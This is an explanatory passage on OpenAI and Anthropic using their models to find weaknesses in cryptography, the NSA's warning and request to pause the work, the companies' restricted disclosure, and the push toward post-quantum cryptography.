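OpenAI and Anthropic used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They did not want to publish the findings, but they told the US government. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that recent discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

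The restriction follows Toner's approach more than the nuclear model, because the companies were trying to gain time for a repair. Eight technology companies, including both laboratories, urged organisations to switch as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The news site that published Faisal's article also reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificates based on P-256, a widely used standard, on 15 March 2027. Browsers update automatically, but bank terminals and industrial equipment may take years to replace.

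Secrecy may not last that long. A mathematical finding is the kind of compact idea that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider hardest to guard, and the two companies holding these findings are not secure against state hackers. Rivals could also make the same discoveries independently. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

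Even a quick switch would protect only new messages. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they have the means.
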